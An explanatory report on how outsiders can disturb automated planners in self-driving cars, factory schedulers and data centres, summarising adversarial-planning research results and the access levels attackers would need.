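# Security risks of planning systems in factories, data centres and autonomous vehicles: who can disturb them, and how

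## What the planners do and where outside information enters

An automated planner is software that chooses a sequence or timetable of actions to reach a goal efficiently. Planners pick the streets a driverless taxi takes, the order in which a factory machine works through its jobs, and the server on which a data centre runs a computing task. Researchers have studied planning since the early decades of artificial intelligence, mostly on the assumption that nobody was trying to make the planner fail. That assumption is less safe for commercial planners, because much of their information comes from people outside the organisation that runs them, such as pedestrians, customers, suppliers and the tenants who rent capacity in a shared data centre. A change in that information can change the plan even when the planner's code works as intended.

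A planner starts with a description of the current state, a goal, a list of available actions and a cost for each action. Together these form a planning instance, the problem the planner has to solve. *Adversarial Planning* (Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) uses air cargo as an example. The starting state lists where each package and plane is, and the goal lists the airport where each package should end up. The actions are loading, unloading and flying, and each has conditions. For example, a crew can load a package only if it is at the same airport as the plane. The planner looks for the lowest-cost chain of actions from the starting state to the goal, where cost can mean time, fuel, distance or anything else the user chooses to count. Even small problems can have a huge number of possible states (a Rubik's cube has more than 43 quintillion). Many planners therefore use an estimate of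 the remaining distance to the goal to guide their search, instead of examining every state.

The planner is one component in a loop. Sensors, databases or incoming messages supply measurements, and other software turns these into a description of the current state. The planner computes a plan, motors, machines or servers carry out the first steps, and new measurements come in. If these no longer fit the plan, for example because a road has closed or a machine has broken down, the planner computes a new one. Outsiders can affect every part of the planning instance through this loop. A false position reading changes the starting state. A ride request or a purchase order sets a goal. A road closure removes an action, and a traffic report can raise an action's cost. Such a change is called a perturbation when an outsider causes it.

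Vie and colleagues distinguish offline planners, which compute the whole plan before anything moves, from online planners, which update the plan during execution. They give a Mars rover's navigation as an example of the first and a Tesla's navigation system as an example of the second. An offline planner has more time to find a good plan but little ability to adapt it afterwards, so an outsider has to get a false or awkward fact into the problem before the computation starts. An outsider can watch an online planner's plan unfold and interfere along the way, but the planner also gets repeated chances to recover. Many operations use both kinds of planning. A factory, for example, may set its production plan on a Friday and then reschedule individual machines throughout the following week.

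### Self-driving cars

Driverless cars plan on several timescales at once. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen et al., 2022) describes a three-layer design that industry-grade systems typically use. Route planning selects roads from a map to reach a destination. Behavioural planning decides, moment by moment, whether to cruise, stop, turn or change lane. Local planning turns that decision into an exact path, a series of points that the control software follows by steering and braking. For example, when the route includes a left turn at traffic lights, the behavioural layer uses the light, oncoming cars and any pedestrians to decide whether to go, and the local layer plots the car's path through the turn.

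Each layer takes in different information, so each exposes the car to different people. The route depends on the map, reports of traffic and closures, and the passenger's choice of destination. Behavioural planning depends on nearly everything in view of the car's sensors, including other drivers, pedestrians, cones, parked bicycles and a police officer's raised hand. Anyone at the kerb supplies some of this. Local planning uses much of the same information but needs the precise position and size of anything nearby.

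Fleet dispatch plans for many vehicles together. It decides which car answers which ride request, where idle cars wait and when they charge, and its goals come largely from ordinary customers. Robotaxis do much of their driving without a passenger as a result of dispatch decisions. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed figures from California's utilities regulator for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state from July to September 2026, 47.9% of them with no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were taking up positions in new territory, but the data are not enough to tell.

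People also feed information into these planners. In remote assistance, human staff answer questions from driverless vehicles that are unsure how to proceed. In the same quarter, Hubbard counts 161,824 stops at which Waymo's remote team helped a car, or about 4 for every 100 rides and some 1,760 a day in California alone.

Engineers can write the rules of behavioural planning by hand or train a model to make the decisions. In 2022 Wan and colleagues described hand-written rules as the general practice in industry-grade systems, because learned planners were still experimental, hard to debug and hard to hold to safety rules. That description is now dated. Tesla, for example, moved its driver-assistance software on city streets to an end-to-end neural network in 2024, and language models, which take text as input, now serve as planners in other fields. A learned driver blurs the boundaries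 between the layers, but the car still needs a destination and a view of the road, and outsiders still supply part of both.

### Factories

A factory plans over longer periods, starting with order planning. Software compares customer orders and sales forecasts with the stock on hand and suppliers' delivery dates, and works out what to make, how much, and which materials to buy by when. A manufacturing execution system (MES) then turns those orders into work on the factory floor and records what happens there, including stock levels, machine states and progress on each order. A scheduler assigns each job to a machine and a start time. The scheduler can be a module of the MES or a separate program that reads the MES's records.

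A small example shows why scheduling is a planning problem. Suppose a paint line has three jobs waiting, in the order white, black, white, and the crew needs thirty minutes to clean the equipment at every change of colour. Running the jobs in that order requires an hour of cleaning, but running both white jobs first cuts this to half an hour. Real plants have dozens of machines, due dates, and products that must visit several machines in a fixed sequence, so there are far too many possible timetables to check one by one. Instead, the scheduler searches for a good timetable, much as the air-cargo planner searches for a good set of flights.

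Most of the scheduler's information comes from records. It treats a machine as available because the MES lists it as available, and material as present because a worker scanned a pallet. A passer-by cannot alter these records. Customers have some influence over them through placing, changing and cancelling orders, as do suppliers through confirming or moving delivery dates. To go further, an attacker would need a foothold on the plant's network, a job inside the plant, or a position at a company that supplies or maintains its equipment. A bad timetable can do more than cause delays, and Vie and colleagues note that poor scheduling in chemical manufacturing can harm product quality and cause equipment failures.

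### Data centres

In job placement, a data-centre scheduler chooses a server for each piece of computing work. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software across groups of servers, first discards the servers that cannot provide the processor time and memory requested for the job. It then scores the remaining servers by rules such as spreading the work evenly, and picks the one with the best score. By default, the capacity check uses the amounts the job's owner requested, even if the job later consumes more or less. Where tenants submit their own jobs, they therefore directly set an important number in the planning instance.

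An autoscaler adds or removes computing capacity as demand changes. The standard one in Kubernetes multiplies the current number of copies of a program by the ratio of measured load to target load, and rounds up. If four copies are running at 90% of their processor allowance and the target is 60%, the autoscaler raises the number to six. Anyone can affect the measured load on a public website by visiting it.

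The cooling needed in each part of a data centre depends on the computing work done there. *Thermal Management in Large Data Centers* (Saridou, Bendiab and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which air-conditioning units push cold air under a raised floor and into the aisles between racks of servers. The air absorbs the servers' heat, passes into separate hot aisles and returns to the units. Hundreds or thousands of sensors track temperatures, especially where air enters the servers. If an inlet reading exceeds a set threshold, some servers or whole racks shut down to avoid permanent damage.

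Operators have reasons to keep the safety margin thin. Saridou and colleagues cite a 2013 study by the US General Services Administration that recommended 22 to 26°C and estimated that each extra degree saves 4 to 5% of energy costs. They also describe power oversubscription, in which a data centre hosts more servers than its power infrastructure can support. This works as long as the servers do not all draw heavy power at once. Tenants decide how hard their own machines work, so they partly determine how much heat and power the building has to handle.

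Autoscalers of this sort and thermostats are barely planners, because they apply a rule to the latest reading and do not search through sequences of actions. But their output changes the problem the scheduler solves next. When visitor numbers surge, the autoscaler requests more copies, the scheduler places them, and the chosen servers heat up. If a hot rack then shuts down, the scheduler cannot use its capacity in the next round of placement.

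### Systems in service in late 2026

Waymo leads the robotaxi industry in the United States. Gil (2026), in *Uber's Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area*, puts its fleet at roughly 4,000 vehicles across more than a dozen metropolitan areas. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a report by the news site Semafor that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027.

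Those cars currently carry no passengers on freeways. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any freeway in the state on 11 November 2026. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on US 101 on 5 November, and that a day later another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo had already halted freeway rides once that year, in May, after earlier drives into construction zones. It filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. Waymo still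 provides more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets.

The November incidents are relevant to security because road crews in effect changed the car's planning problem with a closed lane in one case, and police officers did so with a line of patrol cars in the other. Neither account of the incidents mentions an attacker.

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, has reached 30 cities. It covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 390 million in total by the end of October, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, a report on Baidu's quarterly results. Its operations in these cities are at very different stages. *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes commercial driverless rides in Shenzhen and Dubai, road tests in London, and driverless test mileage on Hong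 Kong's airport island. In Wuhan, long the service's main testing ground, a number of cars stopped abnormally in late March 2026, and commercial rides ceased across the city. By November Apollo Go was running road tests in one district to prepare for a staged return. Huxiu also writes that some areas had already resumed service, so it is unclear how much of Wuhan has robotaxis again. Baidu does not publish the size of its fleet.

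Smaller rivals are close behind. Gil reports that Amazon's Zoox carries riders in Las Vegas and selected passengers in San Francisco, and that Uber, Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro began tests without safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area in November, with a commercial launch due in early 2027.

Less public information is available about factory and data-centre planners than about robotaxis. A robotaxi company needs permits and, in California, has to file trip figures, whereas a manufacturer can generally install a new scheduler without doing either. The last three rows of the table therefore describe types of product in ordinary commercial use, without deployment counts.

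| System | Status in late 2026 | Main planning inputs | Outsiders with influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 4,000 cars (Gil); over 500,000 trips a week, none on freeways (Popa) | Sensor data, maps, ride requests, answers from remote staff | Riders, other drivers, pedestrians, road crews, police |
| Baidu Apollo Go | 30 cities, from road tests to commercial driverless rides; Wuhan returning in stages (Huxiu) | Sensor data, maps, ride requests | Riders, other drivers, pedestrians, road crews, police |
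| Commercial MES with a scheduler, such as Siemens Opcenter | On general sale | Orders, due dates, stock records, machine states | Customers, suppliers, equipment and software vendors |
| Kubernetes-type scheduler and autoscaler | Open-source, in wide use | Stated resource needs, free server capacity, measured load | Tenants, website visitors |
| Automated data-centre cooling | Standard in large data centres | Inlet temperatures, humidity, airflow | Tenants, through the heat their work produces; sensor suppliers |

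The last column lists people who can affect an input in the normal course of events, without breaking into anything. Whether they could do serious damage depends on the access level (the position an attacker has to hold) and on how much the planner relies on that input.

### Fooled sensors, compromised software and bad problems

An attacker can cause a bad plan by fooling a sensor, breaking into a computer, or giving a correctly working planner a bad problem. Suppose a delivery car has to cross a river, and the planner would normally choose the near bridge, which takes ten minutes, over the far bridge, which takes twenty-five. An attacker could trick the car's perception software into reporting a nonexistent barrier on the near bridge, break into the map server and mark the bridge as closed, or drag a real barrier across the road. In each case the planner receives the same planning instance,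 in which crossing the near bridge is not an available action, and correctly returns the twenty-five-minute route. The planner's log alone would not show which of these had happened.

Wan and colleagues point out that security research on self-driving cars has concentrated on sensing, with many studies of how to make cameras and laser scanners miss an object or register a false one. Conventional software security deals with break-ins and with bugs that cause a crash, a hang or corrupted memory. Wan and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities that lead the car to make a poor driving decision, such as stopping permanently on an empty road, even though the program keeps running and the sensors report the scene accurately. They assume the attacker can only place ordinary objects around the car, and they exclude obstacles put directly in its path, because a car should stop for those.

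That exclusion separates two situations that are easily confused. The barrier on the bridge gives the planner a worse problem, which it solves correctly. An improved planner may find a better detour, but it cannot restore the bridge. A box on the verge that brings a car to a halt barely changes the problem. The fault lies in the planner's own rules, which treat a harmless object as a blockage, and the developers can repair that.

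Outsiders often cannot tell whether a failure began in perception or planning. Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo car that got stuck for more than ten minutes because of traffic cones that were not blocking its road. They suspect the planner because the screen inside the car displayed the surroundings correctly, but they are not certain, and Waymo published no official account of the cause. In the freeway cases of 2026, cars made the opposite mistake and drove into closures, but it is no easier to tell whether perception or planning failed. The DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can, in Popa's paraphrase, "detect and respond to" construction zones, which covers both perception and planning.

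Wan and colleagues acknowledge that these unwanted stops can also occur naturally, without an attacker, which makes them a safety problem as well as a security one. An attacker could choose when and where the vehicle stops, for example by making it stop repeatedly on a highway ramp.

What an operator can do about a bad plan also depends on where the problem came from. A second sensor may show that the phantom barrier on the bridge isn't there, and tighter access controls may keep the intruder out of the closure records. Neither helps against the real barrier, because the sensor readings are correct and the software hasn't been tampered with. The operator can accept the longer route or send someone to move the barrier.

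## How small changes to a planning problem raise the cost of the plan

The barrier on the near bridge delayed the delivery car by only fifteen minutes because there was a second bridge. Without the second bridge, the barrier would have stopped the delivery. The harm from a perturbation therefore depends on the planner's alternatives, which researchers can work out in advance. Several groups have done so by treating the attacker's choice as a separate optimisation problem.

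### The attacker's problem

Vie and colleagues write a planning instance as (initial state, goal, O), where O is the set of available actions. Each action names specific objects, as in "load package 1 into plane 2 at San Francisco". A general rule like "load" produces one action for each combination of package, plane and airport, so O often contains thousands of actions.

Let C(O) be the lowest cost of any plan that uses only actions in O, with C(O) = ∞ if no plan reaches the goal. The attacker can delete a set R of at most k actions and chooses R to maximise C(O \ R), the lowest cost of any remaining plan. Vie and colleagues use values of k no greater than ten.

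The budget k counts deletions in the model, which may differ from the number of events in the world. One broken machine removes every job step it could have performed. In a maze, a new wall on a square removes all of the up to four moves into it, although *Adversarial Planning* describes this in its abstract as removing a single action.

Deleting actions can never lower the minimum cost of a plan, because any plan that works with the remaining actions also worked with the full set. Torralba, Speicher and colleagues (2021) use this fact in *Faster Stackelberg Planning via Symbolic Search and Information Sharing* to speed up the search for the most damaging sabotage. But it applies only to the lowest-cost plan, and many planners return a reasonably good one instead.

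### Three routes to one customer

Suppose a delivery van can reach a customer by three routes that share no roads and take 10, 12 and 17 minutes. The planner chooses the 10-minute route.

| Roads closed | Best choice for the attacker | Cheapest remaining plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 minutes |
| 1 | Any road on the 10-minute route | 12 minutes |
| 2 | One road on each of the two fastest routes | 17 minutes |
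| 3 | One road on every route | None |

The damage depends on which roads are closed. Closing a road on only the 12-minute route changes nothing, and closing two roads on the 10-minute route does no more damage than closing one. If the closures are well chosen, the first adds two minutes to the delivery, the second adds another five, and the third makes the delivery impossible.

The spare routes protect the van only because they are separate. If all three left the depot through the same gate, an attacker could cut them all off by blocking that gate. To judge how exposed a plan is, an operator needs to know how much the next-best plan costs and which actions the alternatives share. The number of possible plans is a poor guide, since a road network can have thousands of routes that all cross one bridge.

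Raising the cost of an action works in a similar way, up to a limit. If a false report adds one minute to the fastest route, the route appears to take 11 minutes and the planner keeps it. If the report adds half an hour, the planner switches and the van loses two minutes, as it would if the road had closed. Some attackers may care less about delay than about where the traffic goes. *Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges* gives the example of someone who diverts traffic across a toll road that he owns. If the toll road were on the 17-minute route, he would have to close both faster routes, or make the 10-minute route look more than seven minutes slower and the 12-minute route more than five minutes slower.

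Independent sub-goals also limit the damage. If the operator has ten such deliveries to make, each with its own van and roads, the total is 100 minutes, and one closure raises it to only 102 because the planner has to change just one delivery. The formal definition doesn't capture all of this protection, because it treats the goal as all or nothing. An attacker who cuts off one customer makes the cost infinite, even though a human dispatcher would still deliver the other nine parcels. Torralba and colleagues extend the model to goals that the planner can give up for a penalty, which is closer to how most businesses would respond.

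### Why the best attack is hard to compute

Anyone can find the right roads in the example by looking. An attacker needs an algorithm for larger problems, and Vie and colleagues explain why two obvious ones fail.

The minimum-cut algorithm finds the smallest set of links whose removal separates two points in a network. An attacker could draw every possible state as a point and every action as an arrow between states, then cut the start off from the goal. But the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the problem's description, so the network soon becomes too large to draw. The smallest cut may also contain more links than the attacker can remove. In the three-route example it contains three roads, so an attacker who can close only two cannot make the cut.

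A brute-force attacker runs the planner once to find the original plan, then once more for each of its p actions, with that action deleted. This finds the best single deletion if the planner returns lowest-cost plans. For k deletions, the number of runs grows roughly as p to the power k. With a plan of 20 actions and four deletions, that is 160,000 runs, or 111 days at a minute each. Vie and colleagues describe the two-deletion version as a test of every pair of actions in the original plan, but that would miss the best attack on the van, because both closures would fall on the 10-minute route. The attacker has to compute a new plan after the first deletion and choose the second from that plan's actions, which takes a similar number of runs.

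Vie and colleagues also prove that the attacker's problem is NP-hard. No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case, and one that did would lead to fast methods for every problem in the class NP, which includes many routing and timetabling problems. Their proof starts from the "most vital arcs" problem, which is to choose the k roads on a map whose removal most lengthens the shortest path between two places. *Enhancing Network Resilience through Machine Learning-powered Graph Combinatorial Optimization* (2023) credits Bar-Noy and colleagues with proving this problem NP-hard. Any such map converts easily into a planning instance. The starting place becomes the initial state, the destination becomes the goal, and each road from i to j becomes an action "move from i to j" with the same cost. Deleting k actions is then equivalent to removing k roads, so a fast method for the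 attacker's problem would also solve the road problem quickly.

Behnke and Steinmetz (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification*, classify more exactly the difficulty of a broader version of the problem, in which the saboteur also has to plan, for instance by travelling to a road before blocking it. One example is enough to show that a low-cost plan exists, but showing that a sabotage works means ruling out every low-cost plan that might survive it. When plans are short, this puts the saboteur's problem one level above NP in the standard hierarchy of difficulty. With no limit on plan length, sabotage and ordinary planning fall into the same, harder class. Behnke and Steinmetz also found restricted kinds of problem in which a planner can quickly tell whether a plan exists, but deciding whether a saboteur can prevent every plan is NP-complete.

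These results concern the worst case, so they give an operator little protection. *PATHATTACK* (2021) tests an attacker who cuts links in a network to force traffic onto a chosen path. This problem is NP-complete, but the better of the paper's algorithms found the lowest-cost attack in over 98% of more than 20,000 randomised experiments. *Interdiction Problems on Planar Graphs* (2013) reports that, for the most direct form of the road problem, it is NP-hard to guarantee an attack within a factor of less than two of the best one, yet Israeli and Wood solved the problem efficiently on networks of up to a few thousand junctions.

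The best attack is also much easier to compute if the attacker can slightly raise the cost of actions instead of removing them. *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* (2026) traces this to work from 1977 and 1978, which used standard network-flow methods to solve the problem of lengthening roads by continuous amounts. *Optimal Edge Weight Perturbations to Attack Shortest Paths* (Miller, Shafi and colleagues, 2021) shows the same for an attacker who wants to force a particular path. The best attack on a road network is therefore easier to compute for someone who can falsify delays than for someone who can only close roads.

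### Measuring the whole trade-off

*Adversarial Planning* says that few, if any, earlier efforts had examined attacks on the planning process. It does not cite *Stackelberg Planning* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2018), which had already set up a very similar problem. In that problem, a saboteur moves first, each of the saboteur's actions has a cost, and the victim then finds the lowest-cost plan in the damaged world. The algorithm returns every worthwhile combination of the saboteur's cost and the victim's cost. For the van, these would be (0, 10), (1, 12), (2, 17) and (3, ∞).

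Speicher and colleagues built 3,263 test problems from planning-competition tasks and a simulated network-security task. In the transport tasks the saboteur removes roads, and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse, the saboteur adds walls. In the plotted results for two of the transport tasks, many problems became unsolvable after very little sabotage. In others the saboteur could not raise the plan's cost at all, could raise it only slightly, or could raise it only with extensive sabotage. A few added walls made almost all the Sokoban problems unsolvable.

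This analysis has since become practical for larger problems. In *Lifted Stackelberg Planning*, Sauer, Steinmetz and colleagues (2023) tested it on 1,240 synthetic models of web infrastructure, with the defender moving first. Their method completed the exact analysis for 408 of them, compared with 180 for the earlier software. With a faster planner that does not guarantee an optimal plan, it completed 1,108. An operator could use the same calculation to find the few actions that a timetable or route network depends on.

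### Matching known bad patterns

Vie and colleagues wanted an attack that works without such an exhaustive search. Their "window heuristic" relies on the fact that large problems often contain small arrangements that also occur in easy problems.

The attacker first generates many simple problems of the same kind and uses brute force to find the most damaging deletion in each. The software then saves a small region around that deletion, called a window. In a maze, a window is a three-by-three block of squares, and the damaging change puts a wall in the middle. In other problems, it is a chain of four states linked by three actions, and the change removes the last action. In air cargo, for example, one window is a few moves that end with a plane unloading a package at its destination, and deleting the unloading action makes the earlier moves useless.

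The names of planes and airports do not matter, so the software treats two windows as the same if renaming the objects makes them match. For mazes, it does this if rotating one window makes it match the other. It removes facts that stay constant within a window, such as the position of a plane that never moves, and can discard rare patterns. To attack a new problem, it looks for a saved window and applies the change that goes with it. This takes much less computation than brute force, but it may not find the best attack.

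Vie and colleagues define five threat models, which differ in when the attacker acts and what they know. In the table below, "distance estimate" means the estimate that guides the planner's search.

| When the attacker acts | What the attacker knows | Test | Share of plans disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| During execution | Current state, goal, distance estimate, next move | Mazes | 66.86% with one wall, 82.65% with two |
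| During execution | Current state, goal, distance estimate | Mazes | 57.53% with one wall, 79.73% with two |
| During execution | Current state, goal | Mazes | 60.41% with one wall, 82.75% with two |
| Before planning | Initial state, goal, distance estimate | No result reported | – |
| Before planning | Initial state, goal | Seven kinds of competition and applied problems | 41.67% to 100% with up to four deletions |

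### Results in mazes

The maze experiments used D\* Lite, an algorithm that updates its earlier search when the map changes. According to *Fast Replanning*, the project page of the algorithm's developers at IDM Lab, such methods let a robot's path planner deal with obstacles it did not know about at the start. Vie and colleagues built their table of windows from 500 random 15-by-15 mazes, with walls on about a quarter of the squares. The agent could move up, down, left or right towards a single goal, and the attacker placed walls as the agent moved.

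One wall added 2.48 steps on average when the attacker knew the agent's next move, 2.27 when the attacker knew only the distance estimate, and 2.53 when the attacker knew nothing about the planner. Two walls added 4.62, 4.44 and 5.48 steps in the same three cases. These are modest detours. In a grid without diagonal moves, any detour adds an even number of steps, so the smallest delay is two. A journey from corner to corner takes at least 28 steps, and an extra 2.5 would lengthen it by 9% at most. The success rates look more alarming because a two-step detour and a blocked maze both count as successes.

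*Adversarial Planning* gives two sets of success rates for the attacker who knows nothing about the planner. One passage gives 56.52% with one wall and 78.98% with two, while the summary table and the detailed results give 60.41% and 82.75%. This attacker does slightly worse than one who knows the distance estimate on the lower figures, as one would expect, but better on the higher ones. The attackers also used different tables of patterns, with 45 windows in one case and 231 in the other, so the experiment does not isolate the value of knowing the planner.

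Whichever figures are right, the differences are small, and they support Vie and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker needs little knowledge of the software. An agent in a maze has at most four possible moves, and the next one is usually easy to guess. But even the least informed attacker knows where the agent is and where it is going, and can immediately put a wall beside it. The researchers compare the grid to taxi routing in congested midtown Manhattan, but a city grid has many parallel streets. Random mazes have dead ends and narrow passages, so they probably overstate how often closing one street would matter there.

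### Results on airports, orders and data networks

To test attacks made before planning, Vie and colleagues ran Fast Downward, a general-purpose planner that accepts any problem written in a standard notation, on each task. They then deleted the actions that the window heuristic picked and ran the planner again. The attacker used a simpler planner and knew nothing about Fast Downward's settings. Four of the domains came from the 2014 International Planning Competition. The other three covered ground traffic at Munich airport, scheduling a manufacturer's orders, and servers that process and pass on data.

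| Domain | Tasks disrupted, up to four deletions | Average added cost, one deletion | Average added cost, four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport ground traffic | 100% | 4.72 | No plan left |
| Order scheduling | 100% | No plan left | No plan left |
| Floor-tile painting | 95% | 2.60 | 5.05 |
| Robot bartender | 85.71% | 0.21 | 8.57 |
| Hiking | 75% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| Tetris | 70.59% | 9.18 | 16.47 |
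| Data network | 41.67% | 56.75 | 73.83 |

The cost units differ between domains, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The averages leave out tasks that became impossible. This helps explain how the added cost in the hiking domain could fall as the attacker deleted more actions. In some competition domains, deleting three of the more than 500 available actions made 70% of tasks impossible.

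Vie and colleagues attribute the attack's low success rate in data networks to independent sub-goals. If the attacker disrupts one data transfer, the planner can keep its solutions for the others. Floor-tile painting and hiking do not divide up so easily, and both proved more vulnerable. The numbers conflict here too, as the success rate for data networks with four deletions is 58.32% in the text but 41.67% in the table. The two add up to 99.99%, so one of them may be the share of tasks that the attack failed to disrupt. The sample also appears to be small, since five successes in twelve tasks would give 41.67%.

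In one case the attack helped its victim, as six deletions lowered the average cost of the data-network plans by 7 units. By Torralba and colleagues' argument, the deletions cannot have reduced the lowest possible cost. But Fast Downward was using settings that find a good plan quickly without guaranteeing the lowest-cost one, and the deletions pushed its search into areas it had neglected, where it found better plans.

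The same effect makes the cost increases harder to interpret. After a deletion, the planner may fail to find a lower-cost plan that still exists, so some of the increases may be accidental. Vie and colleagues do not compare their chosen deletions with random ones, which would have shown how much of the increase came from choosing well.

The most dramatic results depend on the benchmark leaving out options that a real factory would have. All the order-scheduling tasks became impossible after one deletion, but a real manager could subcontract an order, ship part of it or change the goal. The attacker in the experiment is also very powerful, because the researchers deleted the actions inside Fast Downward as it prepared the problem. An outsider would have to make those actions unavailable in the world or in the records the planner reads. Vie and colleagues survey ways of doing this but do not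 test them on a live system.

### A robot, and planners that slow down

Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to a working system in *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*. They added one false obstacle to a robot's cost map, the internal map on which it plans its path, and left the surroundings unchanged. Their software tried an obstacle at each point along the planned path and kept the one that produced the longest detour. This brute-force search is feasible because it places only one obstacle and the planner, A\*, is fast on a small map.

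In a simulated warehouse with 23 destinations, the attack delayed the robot by 36% on average, or about 18 seconds. On a real four-legged robot, the result depended on the layout:

| Layout | Average delay | Increase in travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 10.07 seconds | 86.08% |
| Turn | 0.23 seconds | 1.75% |
| T-shaped wall | 1.57 seconds | 9.65% |

Szvoren and colleagues count the attack as 100% successful in all three layouts, including the one where it delayed the robot by a quarter of a second. The planner was the same each time, but the time needed for the next-best path differed, as in the van example. The attacker in this study needs to know the robot's map, position and destination, and must either have malicious software on the robot or be able to intercept its messages.

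An attacker can also slow a planner down without removing any good plans. Vallati and Chrpa (2019), in *On the Robustness of Domain-Independent Planning Engines*, added one useless action to the planner's description of the world. The action looked promising but always led to a dead end, such as a state in which an object had vanished. In 20 of 23 combinations of planner and problem, the average slowdown was between 1.1 and 6.5 times, and in the worst case it was 34 times. The plans stayed valid and were no worse than before, so an operator who checked only the plans would notice nothing. The attacker needs write access to the planner's model. Vallati and Chrpa say they use the attacker mainly as a way to study careless engineering.

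This kind of attack depends more on the planner than deletion does, because a better planner can ignore irrelevant objects but cannot use a road that has closed. Alford, Chrpa and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Reformulation and Deception as a Defense Against Automated Cyber Adversaries*, used it against intruders who rely on planners to move through a computer network. Adding irrelevant decoy objects with realistic properties reduced the number of runs that the planner FF solved from all 75 to 40. Two other planners, LAMA and FDSS, still solved every run at almost the same speed.

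Recent work on robustness mostly deals with breakdowns. *A Model for Optimal Resilient Planning Subject to Fallible Actuators* (2024) accounts for the reliability of a robot's moving parts when choosing between very different ways of reaching a goal. *Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures* (2026) describes a planner that looks for paths on which a robot has a known probability of reaching its goal despite such failures. Those probabilities apply to chance faults, but an attacker would choose the part whose loss would most damage the plan. Domshlak's older idea of "k-admissible" plans, described in *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)* (2020), suits attacks better because these plans still reach the goal if an operation fails up to k times, regardless of how likely the failures are.

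## What access an attacker needs and how to judge whether it is realistic

Vie and colleagues deleted actions inside the planner's own software, and Szvoren and colleagues wrote a false obstacle directly into a robot's map. Few real attackers can do either. Most have more limited access, such as a spot on the pavement, a customer account or a stolen password, and can change only the information it lets them reach. Whether an attack is realistic depends on how hard that access is to get and whether anybody has shown that the attack works with it.

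### Five access levels

The access level of an attack is the least privileged position from which someone could carry it out. The table gives examples from each setting. A bystander here is anyone who uses only what is open to the public, including a public website.

| Access level | Self-driving cars | Factories | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Leaves an object beside the road | No clear example | Sends extra visits to a public website |
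| Ordinary customer | Requests and cancels rides | Places and cancels orders | Runs heavy jobs on rented machines |
| Radio proximity | Broadcasts false satellite-positioning signals | Disturbs wireless sensors, if the plant has them | Disturbs wireless temperature sensors, if the building has them |
| Network intruder | Alters messages in the car or on a fleet server | Changes stock or machine records | Changes the scheduler's settings or capacity records |
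| Insider or supplier | Puts altered code into the driving software | Falsifies records during maintenance | Supplies sensors that report false temperatures |

A bystander needs little money and no special skill, and can learn enough about a car's planner by watching how the car reacts. But an object left at the roadside affects only the cars that pass it, so the bystander has to go out again to disturb other cars, and the cars' cameras may film them. An online attack is easier to repeat because a script can visit a website thousands of times, though every visit leaves a network address in the site's logs.

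Customers may pay no more than a taxi fare or an hour's server rental for access. They need little skill and can repeat a request to see how the planner responds. Some can also study the planner in advance. For example, Kubernetes is open source, so a tenant can experiment with a private copy of its scheduler. Customers are easy to trace through their accounts and payment records, unless they use stolen accounts.

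Radio attacks require a transmitter, someone who understands the signal, and some idea of which receivers the planner relies on. They work on any receiver in range for as long as the transmitter runs. A false signal doesn't identify its sender, but investigators can locate a transmitter that stays on.

A network intruder may need only an ordinary computer, but finding a way in takes skill and often a lot of time. The intruder also has to understand the records or messages well enough to change the plan in the way they want. After that, they can repeat the change on many machines, possibly from another country, until someone fixes the weakness. Investigators may be able to tell from the logs what changed, but not who changed it.

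Insiders already have the access and knowledge that an intruder has to acquire. They may need no money and no skills beyond those of their job, but investigators have a short list of suspects. A compromised supplier can affect every customer who installs its product, and those customers may struggle to trace the fault to its source.

### How strong the evidence is

The strongest evidence that an attack is realistic is a deliberate attack on a system in service, because it shows that someone had the access and the motive, and that the attack worked. A prank or protest against a working system also shows that people can get access and disrupt it, but they may have stopped well short of the damage a hostile group would attempt. An accident can expose a failure in deployed software, as when Waymo's cars drove into a freeway closure in November 2026, but it doesn't show whether anyone could cause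 the failure on purpose. Researchers who test real equipment cause failures deliberately, but they choose the conditions and often use a different machine from the one in service. Simulation is weaker still, because the researchers also choose how the sensors, traffic and physics behave. A plausible argument with no results to support it is the weakest evidence.

This order is only a rough guide. An accident in a fleet of thousands of cars may be better evidence about those cars than a test on one laboratory robot, though the cause may be easier to identify in the test.

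Security teams already separate access from evidence of attacks when they score software flaws. Version 4 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale for the severity of flaws, has one metric for the attacker's position, which can be network, adjacent, local or physical (Rapid7, 2023). Another metric covers how far an attack has been developed or used. Its values include "attacked" for flaws that real attackers have exploited, "PoC" for flaws with only a proof of concept, and "unreported" for flaws with no known attack code (Tenable, *CVSSv4 is Coming*).

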